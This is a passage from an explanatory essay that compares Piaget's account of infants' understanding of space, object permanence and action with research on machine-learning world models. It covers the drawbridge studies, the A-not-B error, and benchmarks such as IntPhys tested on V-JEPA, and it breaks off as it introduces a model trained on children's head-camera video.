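A step to the right is then a quarter turn, which changes any pair (p, q) into (−q, p). The turn changes the pair for column 3, (0, −1), into (1, 0), which represents column 0, as the condition requires. A second pair of numbers represents the row in the same way, and a step to the right leaves that pair unchanged.

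This representation uses four numbers, although two are enough to locate the dot. The pair (column, row) also satisfies the definition, but its rule for stepping right, which is to add 1, needs an exception when the column is 3. If a single number represents the column, no fixed multiplication can represent a step right and still distinguish all four columns. Four steps to the right must bring the dot back to its starting point, so the multiplier would have to be 1 or −1, which could at best tell odd columns from even ones.

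A quarter turn applies the same rule to every column, whereas Drescher's program had to learn about each square separately. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) builds the condition into a world model's memory and treats the movements of the camera and of objects as the same kind of operation, much as Poincaré did. The model outperformed comparable models, especially at predicting moving objects outside the camera's view. But its designers supplied the group, so its success shows that the structure is useful, not that a learner can discover it.

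### What still pictures leave open

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues proved that a learner cannot be sure of finding such a representation from still pictures alone. Suppose the learner has an unordered pile of photographs of the dot, one for each position on the grid. In the ordinary world, stepping right leads through columns 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. In another possible world, the same step leads through columns 0, 2, 1, 3 and back to 0. Both worlds produce the same photographs, but a quarter turn in the representation above is right for only one of them. Four columns allow six such cycles, all consistent with the photographs.

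The proof assumes that:

- the pictures are still and in no particular order;
- the learner has no record of which movement led from one picture to another;
- the possible worlds have the same states and the same group of movements, but a movement can lead from one state to another in a different order;
- the learner has no reason to prefer one of these worlds.

The last assumption often fails. Pictures of neighbouring positions usually overlap, so a network that gives similar pictures similar representations can often infer the positions' order. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' own experiment, a network learned the dot's two coordinates from still images. It needed transitions only to learn how each movement changes those coordinates.

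The paper's title also overstates what the proof shows. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction" to mean training on transitions, each consisting of a picture, an action and the next picture. A learner could get these transitions from a recording of someone else's actions, so the proof does not show that the learner must act for itself.

They also trained a network to learn the four-number representation from 15,000 transitions. The operations it learned were very close to the correct rotations, but the researchers had built in a separate pair of numbers for each direction. Without that restriction, the network learned operations that worked but mixed the two directions. The benefits of the group-based representations were modest. They helped a simple classifier work out which action had occurred between two states when data or computing capacity was limited, but every representation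 eventually allowed perfect accuracy.

Real environments also contain actions that do not belong to a group. Eating a biscuit cannot be undone, and a step towards a wall may not move the agent. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that adding a single object to their grid breaks the group structure near that object.

### Space before crawling and without a body

This comparison has the closest mathematical match of any between Piaget and machine learning, because Piaget and the machine learning researchers use the same definition of a group and trace it to Poincaré. But the match concerns what there is to learn, and does not show that infants learn it the way these programs do, or that they have to learn it at all.

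Newborns are the main difficulty for the idea that infants learn space from their own movements. Piaget thought that infants had to construct the constant size of objects. In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a cube at several distances, then showed them the same cube beside one of a different size, placed so that the two images on the retina were equally large. The newborns looked longer at the cube of the new size, so they were responding to more than the size of the image. The newborns in Mounoud's review who stretched an arm towards an object also seem to have had some sense of where it was.

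Spatial abilities that appear a few months after birth are less of a problem for Piaget's theory, because infants move their eyes, head and arms long before they can crawl. The arm in Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's simulation had a fixed base, and it still learned which positions were close together. But a newborn has had only a few days to see what its movements do. The simplest explanation is that some spatial abilities are present at birth and infants build on them.

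Other evidence supports Piaget's sequence. In 1978, Linda Acredolo taught infants to expect something interesting at one of two windows, then moved them to the opposite side of the room. Most six-month-olds still looked to the same side of their body, which was now the wrong side, while most 16-month-olds looked at the correct window. This is the change from a subjective to an objective group that Piaget described, even if infants do not start from nothing.

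A different objection comes from computer vision, where networks now learn a great deal about space without a body. VGGT, which researchers at Oxford and Meta introduced in 2025, computes the shape of a scene and the positions of the cameras from ordinary photographs. Its training data included correct three-dimensional measurements, so it did not have to discover space. RayZer, also from 2025, learned without such measurements by predicting some views of a scene from others, and had to work out the camera positions itself. However, its designers represented each camera position as a rigid displacement in three dimensions, which is the structure that the program with the rat's head had to find.

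Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, is a harder case for Piaget's theory because it has no explicit three-dimensional model. It generates scenes that a user can move through, and the company reported that they stay largely consistent for several minutes. A user who turns away from a wall and then back will usually find it unchanged, so the model has learned something about movements that undo each other. It has not learned a complete group of movements, in which returning would restore the view however long the user had been away.

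## Object permanence in infants and in neural networks

Object permanence is the understanding that unseen things still exist. Piaget would not have credited Genie 3 with it for keeping a wall in place while the user looks away, because his test was whether an infant searches for a hidden object. He found that infants do not do this until late in their first year. Later psychologists measured how long infants look at impossible events, and many concluded that infants know about hidden objects months before they search for them. AI researchers have mostly adapted these looking tests, which can be given to a network that has no body.

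### Piaget's search tasks

When Lucienne was almost eight months old, she dropped a small doll, looked for it and found it. Piaget then covered the doll with a blanket while she watched, and she did nothing.

In *Le développement de la notion d'objet*, Piaget rejected the explanation that infants are too clumsy to search for hidden objects. Infants learn to grasp what they see several months before they search under covers. At six months, Piaget's son Laurent could retrieve a dropped toy if it touched his cheek or chin. If it fell elsewhere, he lowered his arm and gave up.

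At nine months, Jacqueline was reaching for an eraser on her lap when Piaget put his hand between the eraser and her eyes. He repeated this about ten times. If her finger was already touching the eraser, she kept trying until she had it. Otherwise she withdrew her hand, as if the eraser no longer existed.

Piaget concluded that infants of this age see an object as something their own actions can bring back. When Laurent lost a cigarette box he had been swinging, he looked at his empty hand, swung it and looked again. The synthetic items in Drescher's program similarly record what a particular action would reveal.

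| Usual age | What infants can do | What they cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8 months | Look for a thing that falls, and pull out a toy that is partly covered | Uncover a toy that is completely hidden |
| 8–12 months | Lift a cover to get a toy | Search in a new hiding place after finding the toy in an old one |
| 12–18 months | Search where they last saw the toy go | Allow for moves they did not see |
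| From about 18 months | Work out where an unseen move could have taken the toy | |

Piaget dated the first real searches for hidden objects to nine or ten months. Infants then make a mistake known as the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B in full view, but the infant still searches at A. Piaget also saw the error outside his tests, in an 11-month-old who had retrieved a ball from under an armchair. When the ball later rolled under a sofa and the boy could not find it there, he crossed the room and looked under the armchair.

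According to Piaget, the infant still thinks that an object depends on the action that once produced it. In *Object Concept*, the psychologist Johnson (2020) retells a later example in which one of Piaget's daughters, aged 15 months, pointed to her father's office window when asked where he was, although she had just seen him in the garden. Johnson counts hundreds of successful replications of the A-not-B error, but psychologists still disagree about its cause.

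### The drawbridge studies

To find a toy hidden under a cloth, an infant has to remove the cloth and then take the toy. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) pointed out that Piaget's own work dated this ability to combine two actions to about nine months. Younger infants might therefore know where the toy is and still fail the test, so the researchers wanted a test that required only looking.

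Each infant watched a screen that lay flat on a stage floor and swung up and over through 180 degrees, away from the infant, like a drawbridge. The researchers repeated this movement until the infant lost interest. They then put a box behind the screen and showed two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, and then came back to reveal the box in the same place.

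An infant who forgets the box should look longer at the shorter movement, because it is new. But an infant who remembers the box, and knows that solid things cannot pass through each other, should look longer at the full swing, even though it is familiar.

The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event. Two years later, *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the study with younger infants and simpler equipment.

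| | 1985 study | First experiment of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Infants | 21 in the main experiment, average age 5 months 12 days | 24, average age 4 months 14 days, half of them in a control group |
| How the screen passed "through" the box | A one-way mirror switched the view to an identical stage without a box | A platform lowered the box while the screen hid it |
| Control | The box stood to one side of the screen | There was no box |
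| Time the box had been hidden when the screen reached it | About 3 seconds | About 2.5 seconds |

Observers measured looking times through peepholes without knowing which event the infant was seeing. In the 1987 experiment, a trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row or had looked for a total of 60 seconds. Infants in the control group looked equally long at the full and the shorter swing, so a preference for the full swing does not explain the result. Baillargeon also tested infants aged three and a half months. Only those who had lost interest quickly during the first phase looked longer at the impossible event.

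Psychologists call this method violation of expectation. Baillargeon argued that the results count against both the age Piaget gave for object permanence and his explanation of it. If infants develop it by coordinating actions at around nine months, they should not have it at four and a half months.

### Core knowledge of objects

Elizabeth Spelke, who had worked on the 1985 study, argued that infants are born with a system that represents objects as solid, connected bodies that move along continuous paths. Experience adds details, such as how much support a cup needs at the edge of a table.

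One of the experiments behind this view, which Spelke and colleagues published in 1992, avoids the drawbridge experiment's difference in movement. Four-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball fall behind a screen, then saw it on the floor when the screen went up. The researchers then added a shelf above the floor. The infants looked longer when the ball ended up on the floor, in its familiar position, than when it ended up on the shelf. To reach the floor, the ball would have had to pass through the shelf.

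Animals provide evidence that is hard to get from infants, because researchers can control what a newly hatched chick sees. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a small object that they treated as a companion. After the object disappeared, the chicks had to choose between two screens, only one of which was the right shape to hide it. They consistently chose that screen, even when they had never been able to touch the object. The chicks had some practice at rejoining the object behind screens, so the experiment does not rule out all learning, but they had very little time to learn.

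The human evidence from the first months fits the theory less well. Johnson describes experiments in which a rod moves behind a box that hides all but its two ends. Four-month-olds respond as if they had seen one long rod, but newborns respond as if they had seen two short pieces. In another experiment, a ball moves back and forth behind a screen. Four-month-olds treat its path as continuous if the ball is hidden for less than a tenth of a second, but not if it is hidden for more than six-tenths. Six-month-olds treat the path as continuous even with the longer gap.

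Johnson argues that infants who do not perceive one thing as continuing behind another cannot have a working concept of a hidden object, so the concept cannot be innate. He mentions one study, however, that found signs of this perceptual ability in newborns. Learning clearly contributes to the ability. Four-month-olds who first saw a ball move without a screen then anticipated its reappearance from behind one about as well as six-month-olds did, though the benefit faded within half an hour.

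But learning may not be the whole explanation. In a similar test, five-week-old monkeys anticipated the ball about as often as four-month-old humans, and then improved much faster. Monkeys' vision matures about four times as fast as humans', so Johnson takes this as a sign that brain growth matters as well as the amount of experience. Neither Piaget's theory nor Spelke's does much to explain this kind of gradual improvement.

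### Whether longer looking means surprise

Infants may look at something because it is new, because it is familiar or because it moves a lot. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues showed five-and-a-half-month-olds the drawbridge events without first showing them the full swing until they got bored. The infants looked longer at the full swing than at a shorter one, and the difference was about the same whether the screen seemed to pass through a box or there was no box. Rivera and colleagues concluded that infants simply prefer more movement.

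Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied which event infants got used to. They divided 36 infants among three events: a full swing with no box, a swing that stopped at the box, and a full swing through the box. They then showed every infant all three events and a shorter swing with no box. If infants know that the swing through the box is impossible, they should look at it for extra time, whichever event they got used to. Bogartz and colleagues found instead that the infants' preferences for new and familiar events determined how long they looked.

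Leslie Cohen similarly argued that infants prefer a familiar event until they have finished taking it in, and only then prefer something new. An infant still interested in the full swing would look longer at the impossible event for this reason alone. This does not easily explain the results from Baillargeon's youngest group. The infants in that group who lost interest fastest should have been the first to prefer the new, shorter swing, but they preferred the impossible event.

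Marshall Haith accepted that something about the hidden object remains in the infant's mind, but argued that it could be a fading sensory trace. To explain the drawbridge studies, the trace would have to last two or three seconds. Such a trace is much less than a belief that objects exist permanently, but more than Piaget allowed when he wrote that things return to nothingness as soon as infants lose sight of them.

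A larger body of evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. In 2024 Linette Kunin and colleagues combined 76 looking-time studies of how infants reason about objects and people, covering 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. Unexpected events increased looking by 0.29 standard deviations, and events that merely looked new increased it by 0.24. The effect of expectation was larger in older infants, but the effect of visual novelty was not. Habituation, the phase in which infants get used to an event, affected only the response to visual novelty. If looking depended on visual novelty alone, the two effects should have varied together. They found mixed evidence on whether journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect of expectation may be somewhat smaller. The analysis supports the method in general but does not settle whether the drawbridge result depends on expectation.

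### Why infants return to the old hiding place

If infants remember hidden objects at four months, their A-not-B errors at nine months need an explanation. Adele Diamond found that the error depends on how long infants have to wait before they search. At seven and a half months, they make it after waiting less than two seconds, but by twelve months they make it only after more than ten. Piaget's explanation does not predict this, since an infant who thinks that the toy belongs at A should look there even without a delay.

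Diamond argued that the task requires infants to remember where the toy went and to resist repeating a reach that has just succeeded, both of which they find difficult. Both abilities depend on the prefrontal cortex. Diamond also found that adult monkeys with damage to one part of this region make the same error after similarly short delays.

Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues ran the task without a toy. An experimenter drew the infant's attention to a lid at A several times and then to a lid at B, and infants still reached for A. In another version, infants made far fewer errors when they sat for the trials at A and stood for the trial at B. Standing up changes the reach but should not change what an infant knows about a toy, so a memory of earlier movements is a good explanation for the errors.

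To combine these ideas in a simple calculation, suppose each reach to A adds 0.15 to the infant's tendency to reach there again, so four reaches add 0.6. The memory of the toy going to B starts at 1 and falls by a fixed percentage each second. The infant reaches to B if the memory is stronger than the tendency, and to A otherwise.

| Fraction of the memory left after each second | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 10 seconds |
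|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (younger infant) | 0.75, reaches for B | 0.56, reaches for A | 0.06, reaches for A |
| 0.95 (older infant) | 0.95, reaches for B | 0.90, reaches for B | 0.599, reaches for A |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Diamond found, and the two infants differ only in how fast their memories fade. A rule that objects persist plays no part in the calculation. Neither the calculation nor the experiment with the lids shows that real infants lack such a rule. The experiment does show that the error can occur without a hidden object, so the error is weak evidence about what infants believe when an object is hidden.

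### Munakata's network

In 1997 Yuko Munakata, James McClelland and two colleagues used a neural network to explain why infants' looking suggests they know about hidden objects months before they search for them. They first tested whether younger infants fail to search only because they cannot combine two actions. They taught seven-month-olds to get a distant toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button, then placed a screen in front of the toy. When the screen was transparent, the infants pulled or pressed more often if there was a toy to get. When it was opaque, the toy's presence made much less difference, even though the infants had learned the actions needed to get it.

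At each time step, the network received a very simple scene, with a ball in one place and a screen that could move in front of it and away again. It had to predict the next scene, and it adjusted its weights after each error. Some of its units also received their own previous activity, which gave the network a memory. It was a world model without actions, and tiny by the standards of current AI.

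At first, the network's activity stopped representing the ball as soon as the screen covered it. This led to an error when the screen moved away and revealed the ball, so training strengthened the connections that kept the activity going. The network's predictions gradually came to differ depending on whether a ball was behind the screen, and the difference lasted longer as training went on.

Munakata and colleagues then added outputs for reaching. They assumed that reaching develops later than looking, so they gave this part of the network less opportunity to learn. As a result, a memory strong enough to affect the network's predictions could be too weak to produce a reach. For example, suppose the memory of a hidden object starts at a strength of 1, and looking requires at least 0.3 while reaching requires at least 0.6. If the memory keeps 70% of its strength each second, 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is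 left after three seconds, which is enough for looking but not for reaching. If it keeps 90%, 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 is left, which is enough for both.

This explanation treats knowledge of hidden objects as a matter of degree, so researchers do not have to decide whether a five-month-old "has" object permanence. But the delay between looking and reaching comes partly from an assumption they built into the model, so the explanation is more convincing if it also predicts something new. Jeanne Shinskey and Munakata reported such a result in 2003. Six-and-a-half-month-olds searched more for a toy hidden by darkness than for one hidden under a cloth. In the dark, infants do not see a cloth where the toy used to be, so nothing competes with a weak memory of the toy. Jacqueline's reaction to her father's hand over the eraser fits the same explanation.

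### Surprise as prediction error

Researchers who test networks with violation of expectation replace looking time with prediction error. A world model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the features of the next part. The researchers then measure the distance from what comes next:

S(t) = ‖pred(enc(frames up to t)) − enc(frames after t)‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Researchers call S(t) the model's surprise, but the term doesn't imply any feeling. They calculate it at many moments in a possible clip and an impossible one, then take either the average or the highest value for each clip. The model passes if the impossible clip has the higher score.

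The clips have to match closely, or a model could pass for the wrong reason. IntPhys, an early benchmark of this kind by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, uses sets of four clips. In the object permanence sets, the clips differ in whether a ball is present before a screen blocks the view, afterward, both times or neither.

| | Ball there afterwards | No ball afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Ball there before** | Possible | Impossible |
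| **No ball before** | Impossible | Possible |

This is exclusive-or again, so the model has to relate the beginning of the clip to the end.

The first well-known success came in 2022, when Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published PLATO, a neural network trained on computer-generated videos of simple objects. Its prediction error was higher when objects vanished, jumped from place to place, passed through each other, changed shape or colour, or suddenly changed direction. This effect appeared after training on as little as 28 hours of video. A similar network that did not treat objects separately did much worse.

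But the researchers showed PLATO which pixels belonged to which object in each frame, and helped it follow each object from one frame to the next. It learned how objects behave without having to discover them first, which is closer to Spelke's account of infancy than to Piaget's.

### What V-JEPA learned from video

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a network developed by Meta that received no information about objects. The training program blanks out large blocks of a video, and the network predicts the features of the missing parts. An object that passes through a blank block is much like one that passes behind a screen, so this task may encourage the network to keep track of hidden objects.

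The researchers did not train V-JEPA on any test clips. They compared five copies of a medium-sized version with 20 untrained networks to measure how well a model can score without having learned anything. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the impossible clip had the higher prediction error, which would be 50% with guessing.

| Property | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
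| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel (real films) | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Continuous paths | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |

V-JEPA was not reliably better than untrained networks at detecting changes of colour, failed collisions or solid objects that passed through each other. The drawbridge studies tested the last of these. A model can therefore do well on object permanence and still lack the knowledge that Baillargeon's infants needed to find the drawbridge surprising.

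The largest version of V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues compared it with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and with two models that produce text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did only slightly better than untrained networks. This fits the argument that feature prediction lets a network ignore unimportant detail, but VideoMAEv2 was also trained on different data. Because the text models do not predict video, the researchers instead showed them both clips and asked which was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10–15% of cases. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

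Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require innate core knowledge. In one experiment, a network trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% of pairs right on every IntPhys property. An infant of three and a half months has probably been awake for around 1,000 hours. However, the network went through its 128 hours repeatedly, processing the equivalent of 30 years of video. The videos were also tutorials, in which adults point the camera at the objects that matter. The result shows that a general learning method can acquire some expectations about objects from video, but not that infants acquire them this way. The chicks also had far less experience than the network.

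### How much a pass depends on the test

Comparing matched pairs makes the task much easier. On the IntPhys object permanence clips, V-JEPA's average error was about 0.56, and impossible clips raised it by only about 0.008, or 1.4%. That difference is enough to identify the impossible clip when everything else is the same, but with unmatched clips, a busy possible scene can easily have a higher error than a simple impossible one.

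Garrido and colleagues therefore also scored single clips, using the highest prediction error in each clip instead of the average. The next table gives error rates for the largest V-JEPA and for people Riochet and colleagues recruited online. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Task | Who or what | Permanence, in view | Permanence, behind a screen | Continuity, in view | Continuity, behind a screen |
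|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | V-JEPA | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Pairs | People | 10% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
| Single clips | V-JEPA | 8.0% | 28.1% | 7.8% | 43.9% |
| Single clips | People | 18% | 30% | 28% | 47% |

On single clips, V-JEPA did much worse when the violation happened behind a screen than when it was visible, and its accuracy for continuity was close to chance. People did even worse. Since adults know that balls cannot jump from one place to another, their errors suggest that the clips were hard to follow or that some participants were not paying attention, so matching human accuracy here is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

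V-JEPA's memory is also very short. On IntPhys, each prediction covered a window of about two seconds, including both input and predicted frames, and the model can detect a violation only if the evidence fits into that window. The researchers found that it often did best when it received only a few frames and predicted many. They suggest that predicting a visible ball's future may be easier for the model than remembering a ball that has already disappeared. If so, some of its success at object permanence depends on predicting from frames in which the object was still visible. Infants in the drawbridge studies, by contrast, had to remember a box that had been out of sight for two or three seconds.

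In June 2025, Meta researchers released IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark that tests permanence, unchanging properties, continuity and solidity in detailed, realistic scenes. People got nearly everything right, while most of the models tested scored at or close to 50%. This comparison is more informative than the earlier one because the people's scores show that the clips are clear. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the possibility that more or better video will not be enough to close the gap.

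Some other tests of physical understanding do not cover object permanence. Physion, from 2021, tests whether a model can predict if two objects in a simulated scene will touch, and has no clips in which a hidden object vanishes. The tests that Aw and colleagues gave their Zero-shot World Model also omit permanence. A high score on such a benchmark can be good evidence about how a model handles collisions or support, but not about how it handles hidden objects.

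### From surprise to search

A model can show high prediction error when a ball fails to reappear without having a plan for getting the ball back. V-JEPA, as Garrido and colleagues tested it, could not search for anything because it cannot take actions. A five-month-old who stares at the drawbridge also does not search for hidden objects, but for a different reason. Infants have hands and want toys, but what they remember does not yet guide their reaching.

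A test closer to Piaget's would make a program act on an object it can no longer see. Animal-AI, a simulated arena based on experiments with animals, includes tasks in which food rolls out of sight and the program has to find it. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from a 2019 competition in this arena. The programs were about as good as the children at simple navigation but much worse at finding hidden food. These programs are now old, and their failures are as ambiguous as Lucienne's, because a program that does not go behind a wall may have lost track of the food or kept track of it but been unable to plan a route.

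Memory Maze, also from 2022, separates the two possibilities somewhat better. A program moves through a maze with several coloured balls and earns a reward each time it reaches the colour it is told to find. A program that remembers where it saw the red ball can go straight back, while one without memory has to explore again. Jurgis Pasukonis and colleagues found that programs, including one with a world model, did well in small mazes but fell short of people in large ones. To succeed, a program needs a latent state that still encodes the ball's position and can guide its movements. But the balls do not move, so the maze does not test whether a program can follow an object to a new hiding place.

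The A-not-B task would test this, but a program could pass it without understanding any more about the toy than an infant who fails. If the program starts each trial with an empty memory and fixed weights, its earlier reaches to A cannot affect the next one. Programs that retain information from earlier trials can make a mistake similar to the infant's. In 2024 Pengrui Han and colleagues gave language models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A, followed by a question for which it was B. The models often chose A, even though this task, like the experiment with the lids, involved no hidden object.

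## Whether a learner must act or can learn by watching

V-JEPA learned something about hidden objects from recorded video, without controlling the camera or the objects. Piaget held that knowing an object means acting on it, so networks that learn by watching are the hardest for his theory to explain. Psychologists had already debated for decades whether learning requires action, drawing on studies of kittens, babies and people who cannot move their limbs.

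### The paired kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs inside a lighted, striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. Bars connected the harness to a basket carrying the other kitten, so the basket moved and turned whenever the first kitten did. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw by walking.

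Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The kittens that had ridden caught up after two days of running free in a lighted room.

Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, describe a follow-up in which each kitten served as its own control, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. The kitten later avoided the cliff only when it used the eye that had been open during walking. Timidity or weak legs cannot explain the difference, because the same kitten was tested with each eye.

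Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. One team suspected that the riding kittens were bored, so it gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow side without having walked, but kittens that had the same amount of light and less to pay attention to could not. Attention may have mattered more than walking, though all these kittens could move their heads.

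It is also unclear what the riding kittens lacked. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* points out that they may have seen the drop just as well as the others did, but had not yet learned to use what they saw to place their feet.

Held's experiments with adults led to a similar dispute. People who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. They did not learn even if they controlled the wheelchair themselves, so choosing where to go was not enough. Held concluded that people have to practise the particular movement they need to correct. But several later studies found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the 1970s most researchers thought that people's own movements help them adapt but are not essential.

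### Crawling and sticky mittens

Joseph Campos and colleagues argued in a 2000 review that crawling changes how infants think. When an adult lowers infants towards the deep side of a visual cliff, the hearts of those who have been crawling for some weeks tend to speed up, a sign of wariness, while those of infants the same age who cannot yet crawl usually do not. Infants who could not crawl but had spent at least 40 hours in a wheeled walker reacted much as crawlers did, which suggests that maturity alone does not explain the difference. Eight-month-olds who crawled on hands and knees, or had used a walker, were also better at finding hidden objects.

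Most of these comparisons did not assign infants to groups at random. In 2013 Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues randomly assigned some infants who could not yet crawl to learn to drive a small motorised cart. The drivers later became more wary of the cliff than the other infants. This is good evidence that moving around by oneself contributes to wariness of heights, but wariness differs from seeing depth, which infants can do months before they crawl.

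Karen Adolph's research suggests that what crawlers learn is also quite specific. Infants who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling have to learn again when they start to walk. They seem to learn what their bodies can manage in a particular posture, since general knowledge about drops should have carried over to walking.

In a 2002 study, Amy Needham and colleagues tried to give three-month-olds experience of grasping before they could grasp. The infants played at home for about ten minutes a day, over roughly two weeks, wearing mittens that stuck to the edges of toys. With the mittens off, they then explored new objects more actively than infants who had not had this practice. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues reported that a few minutes of play with such mittens also affected how three-month-olds watched other people. Infants who played before watching, but not those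 who watched first, looked longer when a person reached for a new toy than when the person reached for the old toy in a new place, as though they had noticed the person's goal.

However, the mittens may not work for the reason Needham gave. When Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and colleagues compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones in 2015, the infants with ordinary mittens made at least as much progress in reaching. Infants therefore did not need to pick toys up to improve, and being propped in front of toys every day with an encouraging parent may have been enough. Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck reviewed the research on sticky mittens in 2021 and concluded that the evidence did not establish the effect or its usual explanation.

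A further difficulty is that infants this young can make sense of some actions without any mittens. In 2019 Shari Liu and colleagues ran five experiments in which 152 three-month-olds watched a person reach for an object, either directly or by a needlessly long path. When the person's touch made the object change, the infants looked longer at the inefficient reach. They did not look longer when the hand stopped just short of the object and the change came after a delay. These infants could not yet pick things up, so they had not learned about reaching and its effects by doing it.

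### People who cannot reach or walk

Studies of children born with missing or malformed limbs suggest that infants do not have to handle objects to understand them. Thérèse Gouin-Décarie, a Canadian psychologist who used Piaget's tests, studied 22 young children whose limbs had not formed properly because their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide. Many scored in or near the normal range on a test of mental development, and most understood that hidden objects still exist. In 1973 Claire Kopp and Julie Shaperman described a boy born without arms or legs whose thinking was also developing normally.

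Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that weakens the muscles but spares the parts of the brain involved in thinking. James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer studied small groups of children with the disease who were about two and a half years old and had never walked. These children searched for hidden toys as well as healthy children did, and in one task they did better. In that task, an adult left a toy under the second of three cloths and then moved the empty hand on to the third, where healthy children often searched. Rivière and Lécuyer suspected that weak muscles gave the children with the disease more time to resist a hasty reach. When they later put small weights on healthy children's arms, those children improved too.

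Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested the related idea that people understand others' actions by silently rehearsing them. In eight experiments published in 2016, adults born with missing or very short arms were as good as other people at recognising, predicting and remembering arm movements they could never have made.

A study of infants with spina bifida, which delays crawling, points the other way. Campos and colleagues tested seven of these infants every month. The infants searched correctly for a hidden object in about 14% of trials before they could move around and about 64% afterwards. They were also older by then, and seven is a very small group, but the improvement came when they started to move around rather than at the usual age.

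All these studies are weak evidence against Piaget because the children in them could still act. The boy without limbs could roll, turn his head, and use his mouth, and adults brought him things. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can usually use their hands a little. The studies do show that infants can learn that objects persist without grasping or crawling, but nobody has studied an infant who could not act at all.

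Some learning seems to need little action. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives two examples in which infants only look and listen. Six-month-olds can tell one monkey's face from another's, but by nine months they specialise in human faces. Between six and 12 months, infants also get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages. Learning to walk is different, because infants roll, crawl and fall over until they find a way that works, rather than starting by copying how adults walk.

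### Why watching can mislead about causes

Dupoux and colleagues also write that systems which learn purely from observation struggle to separate correlation from causation. A simple example shows why.

Suppose a toy has lights, a button that does nothing, and a switch at the back. The lights flash on 80% of the occasions when the toy is switched on, and never when it is off. A baby watches an older brother, who can see the switch and likes to press the button when the toy is on. The baby cannot see the switch. These are the totals after 200 occasions, half of them with the toy switched on.

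| | Brother presses | Lights flash | Brother doesn't press | Lights flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy is on | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Toy is off | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 100 | 8 |

The lights flashed on 72% of the occasions when the brother pressed the button and on only 8% of the others. A baby who relied on these figures would conclude that pressing the button makes flashing nine times as likely. If the baby presses the button at random moments, the toy will be on for half of the presses, and the lights will flash after 0.5 × 80% = 40% of them. The lights will also flash on 40% of the occasions when nobody presses the button, so pressing it makes no difference.

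In general, if *c* is a hidden condition, such as the position of the switch, then

P(flash | press seen) = Σ P(flash | press, c) × P(c | press)

P(flash | own press) = Σ P(flash | press, c) × P(c)

The sums are over the possible values of *c*. Only the last term differs, because the brother's presses, unlike the baby's random ones, carry information about the switch.

But a learner does not have to act for itself. A baby who could see the switch could work out the truth by watching, because when the toy is on, the lights flash on 80% of occasions whether or not anyone presses. Watching would also be enough if the brother pressed at random. The baby's own presses would be just as misleading as the brother's if the baby pressed only on hearing the toy hum. Actions mislead a learner when the choice of action depends on something hidden that also affects the result. Infants who bang on everything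 are well placed to avoid this problem, while recordings of skilled adults are especially likely to contain it, because adults tend to act when they can see that the action will work.

### What a network learned from children's head cameras

The Zero-shot World Model is the most direct test so far of how much a network can learn from what children see. Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView, a collection of 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 children. Most of the recordings come from homes and cover ages from about five months to three years. Another 100 hours or so come from a preschool.

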